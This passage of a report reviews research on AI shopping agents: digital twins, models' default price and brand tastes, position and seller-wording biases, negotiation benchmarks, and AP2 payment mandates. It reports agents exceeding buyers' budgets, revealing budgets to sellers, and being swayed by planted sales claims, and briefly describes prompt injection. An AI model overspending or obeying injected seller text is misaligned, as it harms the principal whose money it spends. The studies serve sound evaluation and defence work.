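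Real business guests valued the club only about 25 percent more than leisure guests did. The descriptions of the student and the business traveller both stated the user's attitude to money outright, so the models were partly following instructions, not simply stereotyping. But they followed those instructions too literally, since most people who want a cheap trip would still pay a little more for a much better room.

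Adding past choices to the description sometimes helped. Given the student persona and three past choices of cheap options, Llama valued the club at HK$181 and free cancellation at HK$164, and none of its valuations were negative. GPT-4o still gave two features negative values.

None of these prompts was based on a real student, so the study can't show whether a shift would have suited one. Testing that requires comparing a model's predictions with what particular people did.

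### Predicting individual shoppers

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such comparison for online shopping. It uses 31,865 Amazon sessions from 3,526 shoppers who agreed to share their data. At each step, a model saw the pages and actions so far and predicted the shopper's next action.

The best model that worked from instructions alone, DeepSeek-R1, predicted 11.86 percent of actions. A much smaller model trained on real sessions reached 17.26 percent. A prediction counted only if it matched the exact search words or button. The models date from 2025 or earlier and saw no product pictures. On a second set of sessions from 51 shoppers, GPT-4.1 predicted 21 percent of actions and the trained model 35 percent.

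For a purchasing agent, the kind of mistake matters more than the low score. People left without buying in 86 percent of the Amazon sessions. The untrained models bought much more often, and they tended to keep shopping when a person would have closed the window. Lu and colleagues suspect that this comes from benchmarks that reward a model for completing a purchase. Training on real sessions reduced the problem. An agent that predicts whether its principal would buy something may therefore predict a purchase too often, and so spend the principal's money on things the principal would not have bought.

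The models in that study knew only about the current session. In *Large Behavior Model*, Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026) gave a model customers' earlier purchases from a retailer and asked it to tell other actual purchases from plausible decoys. With no relevant purchases in the prompt, it did little better than chance. With the names of similar items the customer had bought, its accuracy was about 60 percent. Adding one line that spelled out the similarity raised this to 95.9 percent, compared with 73.4 percent for GPT-5.5. That line makes much of the inference for the model, and the researchers work for the company that developed it. Still, the result suggests that an agent should look up the purchases most relevant to each decision, because a general profile may not contain them.

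### Digital twins

In this field, a digital twin is a language model given extensive information about one person to answer questions as that person would. If twins were accurate, an agent could question them instead of the principal.

For one of the main tests, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other matters, including whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price. Digital twins built from some of each person's answers predicted the held-back ones with 71.7 percent accuracy. When people answered the same questions again about two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers with 81.7 percent accuracy. Random guessing scored 59.2 percent, so the twins closed only a little over half the gap between guessing and people's own consistency.

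In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the participants back for 19 new studies and checked how much the personal information had helped. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses. The correlation measures how well a model predicted which people would give higher or lower answers than others.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
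|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Twins given hundreds of a person's answers were not significantly more accurate than versions given only demographics such as age, income and education. Even with the extra information, the full twins stereotyped people, answering mostly as a typical member of their group would. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed by an average of 0.13 from those of the demographic versions and 0.25 from those of the real people. The twins were also less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education, who can least afford an agent's mistakes.

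Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, tested the question closest to willingness to pay, whether a model can predict if a person would buy a product at a given price, with 30 people and 20 products. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, was right 56 to 57 percent of the time when it received a person's whole survey, and the larger GPT-5.4 was right about 61 percent of the time. The small model improved to between 62 and 63 percent when it received only seven relevant answers, about spending habits and a taste for unusual brands, with rules for using them. People's own repeated answers matched 85 percent of the time.

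Even those figures overstate what the models learned about the person. Deng and colleagues also trained a simple decision tree on real answers, and it predicted 68.5 percent correctly. When they gave it the profiles of other people chosen at random, its accuracy fell only to 65.2 percent. The person's own profile therefore added about three points, and nearly all of the tree's accuracy came from patterns in which products people in general will buy.

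Other kinds of evidence may work better than surveys. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) cites earlier work in which models built from people's own accounts of themselves outperformed those built from demographics. *Your Reviews Replicate You* builds its digital twins from product reviews, which can contain reasons that an order history lacks, such as a battery that died halfway through a flight. Using a long-running German household survey, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) found that models predicted better from people's raw past answers than from written summaries. An agent will therefore probably predict better if it keeps the original orders and remarks than if it reduces them to "budget-conscious student".

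An average agreement rate can also be a poor guide to an individual principal. In *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025), how often a model's choices matched a customer's differed substantially between customers. An agent can measure how well it predicts its own principal by predicting their answer each time it asks for approval and recording whether it was right.

### Combining history with questions

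Because a model's guess about an individual is so unreliable, purchase history is more useful for deciding what to ask than as a substitute for asking. If the agent knows only that the headphones are worth between $100 and $300 to the traveller, with every value equally likely, an exact answer is worth up to $25. Once history has narrowed the range to $140–$190, an answer is worth at most $6.25, and only if the price is near $165. If the price is $150, the answer is worth $1, so the agent might as well buy without asking. In general, when every value in the range is equally likely, an answer is worth at most an eighth of the range's width.

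The traveller's history can also help the agent interpret the prices they say they would pay. If they said they would pay $100 for a backpack and then turned it down at $85, their stated prices may be too high. With a few cases like this, the agent could estimate a correction for this traveller and use it instead of the average correction from Schmidt and Bijmolt's studies.

Asking the principal is better than inferring from past purchases when the record doesn't cover the situation, such as a first purchase of its kind, a present, or headphones that must now fit over glasses. The principal's instructions for the current purchase should therefore override the history. If someone who has never spent more than $60 on headphones asks for a $400 pair, the agent can mention the difference once, in case of a typo, and then do as they ask. It should be more careful about spending extra based on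 history alone, because the principal hasn't confirmed that the old reasons still apply.

People may want to change their buying habits. Someone who is trying to drink less may have an order history full of wine, and an agent that predicted their choices perfectly would keep buying it. The principal should be able to see what the agent has inferred, correct it, and tell it to ignore part of the record. A detailed profile is also risky if sellers can work out its contents from how the agent shops.

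## What agents choose when they have not been told

Even an agent with a good profile of its principal will often face choices that neither the profile nor the request settles. Suppose the traveller asks for noise-cancelling headphones under $250 that will arrive by Friday, and a shop has six pairs that qualify. If the agent knows nothing else about the traveller, the purchase depends on its language model's default taste, which is how much weight the model happens to put on price, quality and brand.

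Suppose two of the six are the pairs from earlier. One has a 20-hour battery, costs $140 and would leave the traveller a surplus of $20. The other has a 30-hour battery, costs $170 and would leave a surplus of $10. The model may consistently overvalue battery life and buy the 30-hour pair every time. It may choose inconsistently, for instance by taking whichever pair the shop lists first. Or it may buy the 30-hour pair because the seller wrote "best seller" in the description.

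The traveller loses $10 in each case, but the remedies differ. A developer can measure a consistent taste and correct for it. Shuffling the list stops a shop from exploiting the model's habit of taking the first item, though the agent will still pick the worse pair some of the time. If sellers' wording sways the agent, the loss is likely to grow, because sellers can find out which phrases work and raise their prices to match.

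### Default tastes in hotel booking

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of models' default preferences. In each task, a model has to book a room in New York for one night, with no information about the guest. The task lists two or three hotels with their prices, star ratings, neighbourhoods, review scores and other details, and the model replies with the letter of its choice. Kireyev built 3,600 of these tasks from 179 real hotels and gave them to 28 models from eight providers.

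Kireyev ran each task twice, swapping the order of the options the second time. A model that always picks the first option will then pick a different hotel, so its habit isn't mistaken for a preference for either hotel. Kireyev also drew a new price and room type each time a hotel appeared, then fitted a logit model to each language model's choices.

Five small models with downloadable weights, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, took the first option listed 88 to 100 percent of the time. Their choices therefore reveal almost nothing about their preferences, and a website could determine what they book by reordering its listings.

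The other 23 models' choices depended on the hotels, and 20 of these models gave precise enough answers for Kireyev to estimate what they would pay for one extra point on the ten-point review scale. At a price of around $250 a night, the estimates ranged from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini, a roughly 16-fold difference. They also varied within the same model family, from $107 for GPT-5.4 to $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano.

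Suppose a guest would pay $50 for one extra point in a room's score, and the agent is choosing between a room at $250 that scores 8.0 and one at $280 that scores 8.2. The higher score is worth $10 to the guest, so the agent should take the cheaper room. GPT-5.4 values the difference at roughly $21, so it would tend to take the cheaper room. GPT-5.4 Mini values it at roughly $44, so it would tend to take the more expensive room, leaving the guest $20 worse off after paying $30 more for a benefit worth $10.

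These differences affect how much agents spend. On identical two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Few people would let a model as small as Phi-4 Mini make purchases for them, but even among the models that chose most consistently, the averages ranged from $247 to $346.

Models with higher scores on a public capability index chose more consistently, but their scores had no significant relationship with how they traded off price against quality. Upgrading to a more capable model may therefore make an agent's choices more consistent without bringing them closer to what the principal wants.

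Among the models whose choices depended on price, about half gave a $20 saving the same weight at any price level, while the others gave it more weight on a cheap room than on an expensive one. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B hardly reacted to price until it passed about $200. GPT-5.4 Nano slightly preferred rooms priced just above the cheapest tenth, which suggests that it treated a very low price as a bad sign.

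### Comparison with human bookers

Kireyev compared these valuations with published research on people. Studies of how review scores affect hotel prices imply that a point is worth about $2 to $22 on a $250 room. Statistical models of real bookings imply from nothing to about $30 for a point on one review platform, or $61 for a point on several platforms combined. All 20 language models valued a point above all these estimates. Their median was $269, so a typical model would pay more than twice as much for a room rated one point higher.

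The comparison is rough, because no people have done the PriceBench tasks. Hotel prices reflect supply as well as what guests want, and people who book online have to search for rooms that PriceBench puts side by side. But the gap is large, and one plausible reason is that the models were not spending their own money.

Even a default that matched the average guest would suit many guests badly. Kireyev calculates from an earlier study that tourists' sensitivity to price varies about fourfold between groups, and that more than a quarter of tourists hardly respond to price.

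The dollar figures also depend on how the question is worded. Kireyev retested six models on a subset of the tasks, with several changes to the prompt. This table shows the dollar value of one review point for each model.

| Model | Original prompt | Told the client is value-conscious | Asked to reason before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | $70 | $215 | $37 |
| Qwen3 4B | $128 | $150 | $56 |
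| Gemma3 27B | $209 | $632 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 | $427 | $176 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 | $748 | $281 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 | $1,063 | $147 |

Reasoning before choosing lowered the valuation in all five models tested this way, and brought two of them within the human range. Since most shopping agents reason before they buy, the original figures probably exaggerate how much a real agent would overpay for quality. The highest valuation was still more than seven times the lowest, and the models' ranking stayed broadly similar. PriceBench is therefore a more reliable guide to which models lean towards quality than to how many dollars they would pay.

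### Brands and favourite products

Models also favour some brands by default. With price and measured quality held equal, 11 of the 23 models in PriceBench preferred all five large hotel chains to an independent hotel. Location explains part of this, since the number falls to seven when Kireyev adjusts for neighbourhood. The strongest preference was GPT-5.4's for Wyndham. Even after this adjustment, the Wyndham name multiplied the odds that the model would choose a hotel by about 3.4. Two models from the same company were no more alike in their brand preferences than two from different companies.

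Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found similar disagreements over everyday goods. They built a mock shop that displayed eight products and told each model to choose for a typical person with no particular requirements. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25 percent of the time. In some categories the models mostly bought a few products and never bought certain brands.

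Newer models also favour certain products. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, asked frontier models for recommendations in 161 product categories, and in 28 of them the same product dominated across every model. Models also tended to recommend their own maker's coding tool (Claude Code for Claude models, Codex for OpenAI's), though some GPT models recommended Claude.

It is hard to tell from an agent's choices alone whether its preference for a brand is a mistake. The agent may favor a chain because the name is evidence of quality that the listing leaves out, or only because the name appeared more often in the training data. Either way, the principal may not share the preference and is unlikely to notice it, because a well-known brand rarely looks like a bad purchase.

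An agent's default preferences can also change without warning. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's purchases in the mock shop shifted substantially from some products to others. In a revised abstract, Allouah and colleagues describe agents' preferences as unstable. A principal who has adjusted to an agent's preferences may have to adjust again after an update.

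### When order decides the purchase

Allouah and colleagues measured how a product's position on the page affects what agents buy. They shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings, review counts and badges, 500 times per category. All three main models favoured the top row, though the preview version of Gemini had favoured the bottom row before the official release. The models differed on columns: GPT-4.1 favoured the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. If Claude bought a product 4.5 percent of the time in the bottom right corner, it would buy the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row.

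The position bias persisted when the models received the products as a plain text list, so it doesn't come from how they read images. For a later version of the study, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues tested three newer models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and again found that position affected each one differently.

How much this costs the principal depends on what else is on the page. For GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. The doubling is probably an extrapolation, since the researchers kept their price changes fairly modest. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) found a much smaller effect when models chose between two closely matched products. The first position was worth at most 3.2 percent of the price for models that were sensitive to price, but 14 percent for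 GPT-4o mini.

The two results are compatible. When two products are nearly identical, a small price gap is the only real difference, so a model that gives weight to price will respond to it. When eight products differ in many ways, which is closer to what most shops offer, price is only one of many differences and position can have more influence.

Models also make plain mistakes. In another test by Allouah and colleagues, the listings were identical except that one had a slightly lower price, and GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 percent of the time. When the only difference was that one listing had a rating 0.1 higher, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 15 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 about 29 percent and GPT-4o about 72 percent. The models did better when the differences were larger. The price errors cost little, since missing a 1 percent discount on $150 headphones costs the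 buyer $1.50.

A more expensive kind of inconsistency appears when agents have to wait for offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for one of the proposals they received. Each agent had instructions to find the lowest-priced business that offered every item and amenity its customer wanted.

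The agents chose the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time. The order of search results had little effect on the choices of Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these models could compare items in a list but didn't wait for more proposals to compare.

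The simulated customers lost nothing by waiting, so taking the first acceptable offer made less sense for them than it might for a person in a hurry. If real agents also take the first acceptable offer, a business can gain more by answering quickly than by cutting its price.

When the agents' searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total surplus fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them. They didn't test this explanation separately.

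### What a seller's sentence is worth

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a sentence on a product page can change what an agent buys. The study used ABxLab, a system that alters web pages before the agent sees them. The agent had two product pages open and was told to put the best product in the cart. ABxLab could add a line to one of the pages, such as a claim that the product was a best seller, was about to run out, or was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site.

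The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models and asked 30 people to make 50 choices each between the same pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each factor added to a product's chance of being chosen.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Extra line | Viewed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 37 | −9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 31 | −2 |
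| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 | −1 | 1 | 89 |
| People | 5 | 9 | 10 | 4 |

GPT-4.1 Nano responded to almost nothing but order. The other three models responded much more strongly than people did to ratings and prices, and somewhat or much more strongly to the extra line. When Cherep and colleagues made the ratings and prices equal, the effect of the line rose to 53 points for GPT-5 and 56 for Claude Sonnet 4.

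The smaller effects for people don't show that people choose better. People also care about things the study didn't measure, such as style, and their different tastes partly cancel out in an average. A single model's preferences stay the same across thousands of similar questions, so they look stronger.

More worryingly, the size of a product's advantage hardly affected the models' choices. Once one product was clearly cheaper, widening the price gap made little difference. An agent that treats a $5 saving much like a $50 one can't make sensible trade-offs, whatever its average preferences.

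Following a recommendation can be reasonable. If Wirecutter actually recommends a pair of headphones, that is useful evidence of their quality. But the percentages in the table leave out the important measure, which is how much more the agent will pay because of such a claim.

Buecheler and colleagues directly measured how much an added sentence is worth to a seller. They showed models two products matched on price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. The sentence's worth is the price increase needed to reach that point. They ran 113,472 trials with seven models, using six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. The table below shows some results for headphones, as percentages of the price. The last column is for Jev, a model tested separately that outputs a probability for each option instead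 of text.

| Sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 customers chose it | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 | 2.0 |
| Number one best seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| Audio experts recommend it | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| Only a few left | 1.6 | 0 or less | 0 | 0.3 |
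| 9 in 10 buyers keep it, against 1 in 10 returns it | 22.3 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the traveller's agent runs on GPT-4o and finds two equally good pairs, one at $150 and one at $165. The listing for the $165 pair includes a line that over 10,000 customers chose this best-selling model. That line offsets a price premium of about 12.9 percent, or $19, so the agent will usually buy the $165 pair, which costs the traveller an extra $15.

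The last row of the table is the clearest evidence of a mistake. If 9 in 10 buyers keep the headphones, 1 in 10 returns them, so both descriptions give the same information. GPT-4o would still pay 22 percent more for the pair with the positive wording, while Llama 3.3 70B and Jev would pay nothing extra.

How often an agent follows a cue can be a misleading measure of the cue's strength. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with only a few left 95 percent of the time, but a price increase of 1.6 percent was enough to cancel the effect.

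A model may accept a large premium because it is insensitive to price, rather than because of the extra sentence. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the best-selling product at more than twice the price of its rival. But when two products were identical and neither had an extra sentence, it still chose the one that cost 10 percent more almost half the time.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The test used only six pairs of headphones, and GPT-4o's premium for the best-selling model ranged from 10 percent for one pair to more than 26 percent for another. Rewording the question changed some of the larger premiums by up to eight percentage points, but the customer-number claims ranked in the same order under every wording.

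Sellers can use AI to find product descriptions that sell better to purchasing agents. Allouah and colleagues showed an AI model a product's description and its rivals' sales, and asked it to rewrite the description without inventing features. A single rewrite raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. About a quarter of the rewrites made a significant difference, and the largest gain was nearly 24 points.

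Shops have even more influence than sellers because they control the badges. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10 percent to 24 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 20 percent with GPT-4.1 and 43 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8 and 9 percent. The models seem to treat the shop's endorsement as more reliable than an advertisement, though the shop may have its own reasons for promoting a product.

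### Whether a clear instruction solves the problem

An obvious objection is that the principal should say what they want. Most of these tests used deliberately vague requests, and a model told only to choose "the best product" has to use its own criteria.

Clear requirements help. When Allouah and colleagues specified a budget, colour or brand that only one product matched, the newer models almost never chose wrongly. But this was a short task on a single page, and agents could still overspend in longer ones. The result also doesn't show how agents choose when several products qualify, as with the traveller's six pairs of headphones.

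Specific requirements may also protect agents against sellers' claims. In Magentic Marketplace, where every customer had specific needs, fake awards and invented customer numbers had little effect on GPT-4.1. In ABxLab, where the agent only had to find the best product, an extra line of text shifted the same model's choices by 30 points. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments differ in many other ways and GPT-4o was vulnerable in both.

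Describing a general preference works less well. Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user was on a tight budget, valued highly rated products, or trusted experts. Each statement made the models follow the named factor and largely ignore the rest. Reusens and colleagues' personas had a similar effect on hotel choices.

Suppose the traveller mentions a tight budget without insisting on noise cancelling, and the shop also sells a basic pair for $100. The basic pair is worth $110 to the traveller, so buying it leaves a surplus of $10, compared with $20 for the $140 pair. An agent that takes the tight budget as an order to buy the cheapest pair leaves the traveller $10 worse off. It has followed the instruction, but the traveller didn't tell it what they would pay for noise cancelling.

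A principal's words can also change an agent's choices in unexpected ways. In PriceBench, all six models put more weight on reviews relative to price for the value-conscious client, who might have wanted a cheaper room. Gemma2 9B valued a review point three times as much as before. "Value" can mean a low price or good quality for the money, and the models seem to have interpreted it as quality for the money.

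Instructions had the least effect on position bias. Allouah and colleagues told models to ignore position, but the bias barely changed. Telling them to prioritise price as well made them much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge, but some position bias remained. The agents in Magentic Marketplace were told to find the lowest price but still accepted the first proposal.

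Telling an agent to distrust sellers' claims can work. When Cherep and colleagues told the agent that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the extra lines lost nearly all their effect. But the agent would then ignore honest recommendations too, and the principal would have to anticipate every kind of claim.

A better instruction would give the agent numbers, such as $50 for noise cancelling and $20 for the longer battery. None of these studies tested this, and the principal may need the kind of questions described earlier to work out the figures. With those figures, ordinary software can subtract each pair's price from its value to the principal and pick the pair with the largest surplus. The language model would only have to identify the features correctly, and its own biases would affect the choice much less.

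Software can also reduce the effect of the order in which offers appear. It can wait until several offers have arrived, shuffle them, ask the model to choose, and then ask again with the order reversed. If the choice changes, the model has no firm preference between the two products, and the software can take the cheaper one or ask the principal. It can also remove promotional sentences before the model reads the page, and check the original source of any recommendation that seems important.

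An agent that has to rely on its default preferences should at least tell the principal what it gave up. A message such as "I chose the $140 pair. For $30 more, you could have ten more hours of battery life" takes a few seconds to read. If the traveller disagrees with the choice, they can change the order, and the agent learns something about what battery life is worth to them.

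## Spending limits, mandates and overspending

A principal who doesn't know an agent's default tastes can still limit what it spends. A limit is easy to state, and ordinary software can enforce it. It stops the worst losses, but the agent can't tell from the limit alone whether a purchase below it is worthwhile. An agent with a $250 limit can still overpay for headphones worth $180. In tests, the newest models rarely exceed a limit, but many still pay much more than they need to.

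### Over budget in 2025

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over real cars, electronic devices and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer was instructed to get the lowest possible price, reject anything over its budget, and avoid revealing the budget unless necessary.

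The researchers gave the buyer five budgets for each of 50 products. For a product with a retail price of $200 and a wholesale cost of $150, the budgets would be $240, $200, $175, $150 and $120. At $120 no price could satisfy both sides, so the buyer should have walked away.

| Buyer's model | Out-of-budget rate | Sometimes paid above retail with the largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36% | Yes |
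| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | No |
| o3 | 2.73% | No |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | No |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.78% | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.76% | Yes |

No buyer went over a budget that equalled or exceeded the retail price, so these averages understate the risk for people with tight budgets. If the average weights all five budgets equally, Qwen2.5 7B's overspending rate on the three lower ones was almost 20 percent.

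With the largest budget, four of the models sometimes paid more than the retail price. Zhu and colleagues read a sample of the conversations and found that this often happened after the seller asked about the buyer's budget. The buyer revealed it, the seller based its next offer on that figure, and the buyer accepted without objecting. GPT-4o mini made this mistake even though it had the lowest out-of-budget rate of the nine models. An agent can overpay and still stay within its budget, for example by paying $230 for a $200 product when its limit is $240.

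Agents with larger budgets also settled earlier. They tended to accept the seller's price once it was within budget, although their instructions were to get the lowest price they could. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't buy without a discount. But that doesn't explain why agents accepted offers so readily when their budgets were at or above retail. A principal who sets a generous limit just to be safe may therefore pay more on every purchase.

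Some agents had the opposite problem and kept pushing for a discount after the seller had stated a firm minimum, until the conversation reached its 30-round maximum. This was most common among weaker models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5 7B. Besides refusing deals above its spending limit, an agent has to recognise when no deal is possible.

The choice of model also affected the price. Among products that every pairing managed to trade, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5 7B each paid about 2 percent more than DeepSeek-R1 when buying from the same strong seller. On $170 headphones that would be about $3.50, and the traveller would not learn of it from a spending limit or a card statement.

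### Newer models and TERMS-Bench

All nine of those models are now well behind the best available. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, most of them newer, in May 2026 with a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Each model took part in 1,800 negotiations over a single price, half as buyer and half as seller.

The other side was a program with fixed rules. A language model worded its messages but did not influence its prices or decisions. Because the researchers knew the worst price the program would accept in each negotiation, they could calculate the available surplus and how much of it the tested model obtained. In a third of the negotiations, no deal could benefit both sides.

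| Agent | Negotiations with a serious rule violation | Deals made when one was possible | Share of available surplus obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 99.3% | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.33% | 95.1% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 99.2% | 61% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.06% | 98.2% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 99.4% | 53% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.06% | 99.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 52.2% | 19% |
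| Simple program, no language model | 0% | 99.9% | 39% |

Seven of the 13 models had no serious violations, and the worst had them in about 2 percent of negotiations. A principal would have lost money less often than that, because the 2 percent includes invalid moves and offers beyond the model's limit that didn't lead to a deal. When no good deal was possible, 12 models never made a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one about once in 600 attempts.

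The models differed much more in the prices they got. Suppose a seller would accept $140 for headphones worth $180 to the traveller. An agent that obtained 69 percent of the available surplus, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, would pay about $152, while one that obtained 52 percent, as Doubao did, would pay about $159. Doubao closed more deals than any other model, so its success rate alone would make it look like the best negotiator.

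GPT-4o mini followed the rules perfectly but still did worse than a simple program that moved each offer 30 percent closer to its limit. The model missed nearly half of the possible deals and got poor prices in the rest.

All 13 models obtained less surplus when the other side's messages gave real clues to its attitude than when they revealed little. The differences ranged from about one to six percentage points and were statistically clear for nine of the models. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the models to concede too much and pressure disrupted their negotiating. A polite seller could therefore cost the traveller a few dollars even if the price stayed well below the limit.

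The benchmark gives each agent its principal's exact valuation and uses that figure as the limit. The traveller's agent has a harder task, because its limit is $250 for headphones the traveller values at $180. Since the limit and the valuation are always the same in the benchmark, it also can't show whether newer models still settle earlier when only the limit rises.

### What the principal signs

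The limits in both tests were only instructions to the model. A payment system can enforce limits separately by using a mandate, which is a machine-readable record of what the principal has authorised. Google announced one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure sign-in.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to authorise a purchase. If the traveller is present, they approve the final cart. If they want the agent to buy while they are away, they approve a set of conditions in advance, and the purchase goes as follows:

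1. The traveller describes what they want. The agent repeats back what it expects to buy and drafts the conditions.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows the traveller the draft. They prove their identity, for instance with a fingerprint, and sign two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and where, and the payment mandate covers how it may pay and how much. Both contain a key that ties them to this agent, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
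3. The agent shops and fills a cart. The merchant signs a record of its contents and price.
4. The agent signs a "closed" version of each mandate for that particular cart. A code calculated from the merchant's record links both mandates to the cart, so that nobody can use them for a different one.
5. The company that holds the traveller's card details checks the payment against the traveller's conditions, then releases a payment token.
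6. The merchant checks the cart against the conditions for the checkout, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that cart. The agent receives signed receipts.

If any check fails, the purchase stops. The merchant or the card company can also ask the traveller to come back and approve the final cart. All the checks run in ordinary code, so a seller can't get past them by persuasion, as it might with a language model.

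UCP, a companion standard for the shopping steps, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds, but neither description covers whether the purchase was a good one.

### What a price ceiling cannot express

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the conditions a principal can set. These are the main ones, applied to the headphones.

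| Condition | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Items and quantity | One pair, from a list of two models | Which model is the better buy |
| Merchants | Any of three named shops | Whether another shop charges less |
| Amount | At most $180 | Whether the pair is worth its price |
| Payment date | No later than Thursday | Whether the pair arrives by Friday |
| Repeat purchases and total budget | Monthly, at most 12 times, $240 in all | Whether the principal still wants the item |

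The item condition requires the cart to contain exactly the listed items in the listed quantities, so a shop couldn't add a $20 warranty as a separate item. But the check uses product codes rather than descriptions, so the agent has to turn "noise-cancelling headphones" into a list of particular models before the traveller signs. If it lists the wrong model and the traveller doesn't notice, every later check will pass.

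Even a correct list with accurate ceilings doesn't ensure a good choice. The traveller values the 30-hour pair at $180 and the 20-hour pair at $160, and could sign a separate mandate for each with those values as the ceilings. Suppose the agent finds the 30-hour pair for $170 and the 20-hour pair for $140. It could buy the 30-hour pair, which leaves the traveller with $10 of surplus instead of $20, and still pass every check, because the checks apply only to the final cart, which doesn't include the better offer.

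Developers can add new types of conditions to AP2. A condition requiring the agent to pick the best offer would need the principal's valuations and reliable evidence of the offers the agent turned down. A simpler rule, such as paying no more than 5 percent above the lowest price at a list of approved shops, would be easier to check because software could look up those prices itself.

AP2 has a more modest aim, so these gaps aren't flaws in it. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in text that it reads. They therefore treat the agent itself as a possible attacker. According to AP2's documentation, the conditions limit the worst that can happen even if the agent chooses badly.

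Limiting the worst case still requires care. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, but one example in its documentation gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer who confused the two could set a limit 100 times too high or too low. A malicious agent might also use one mandate to approve several carts. AP2 forbids this and requires the agent to wait for a rejection before it tries again, but card companies and payment processors are allowed, not required, to refuse overlapping purchases.

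### Approving each purchase

Instead of setting conditions in advance, the principal can approve each purchase. The table shows the expected loss under each approach, relative to an agent that knows the true valuation. It uses the traveller's $180 valuation and prices equally likely to fall anywhere from $100 to $300. It assumes that the traveller judges each offer correctly, and it does not count the time this takes.

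| Agent's estimate | No safeguard | $250 limit | Approval of every purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130 | $6.25 | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| $220 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $0 |
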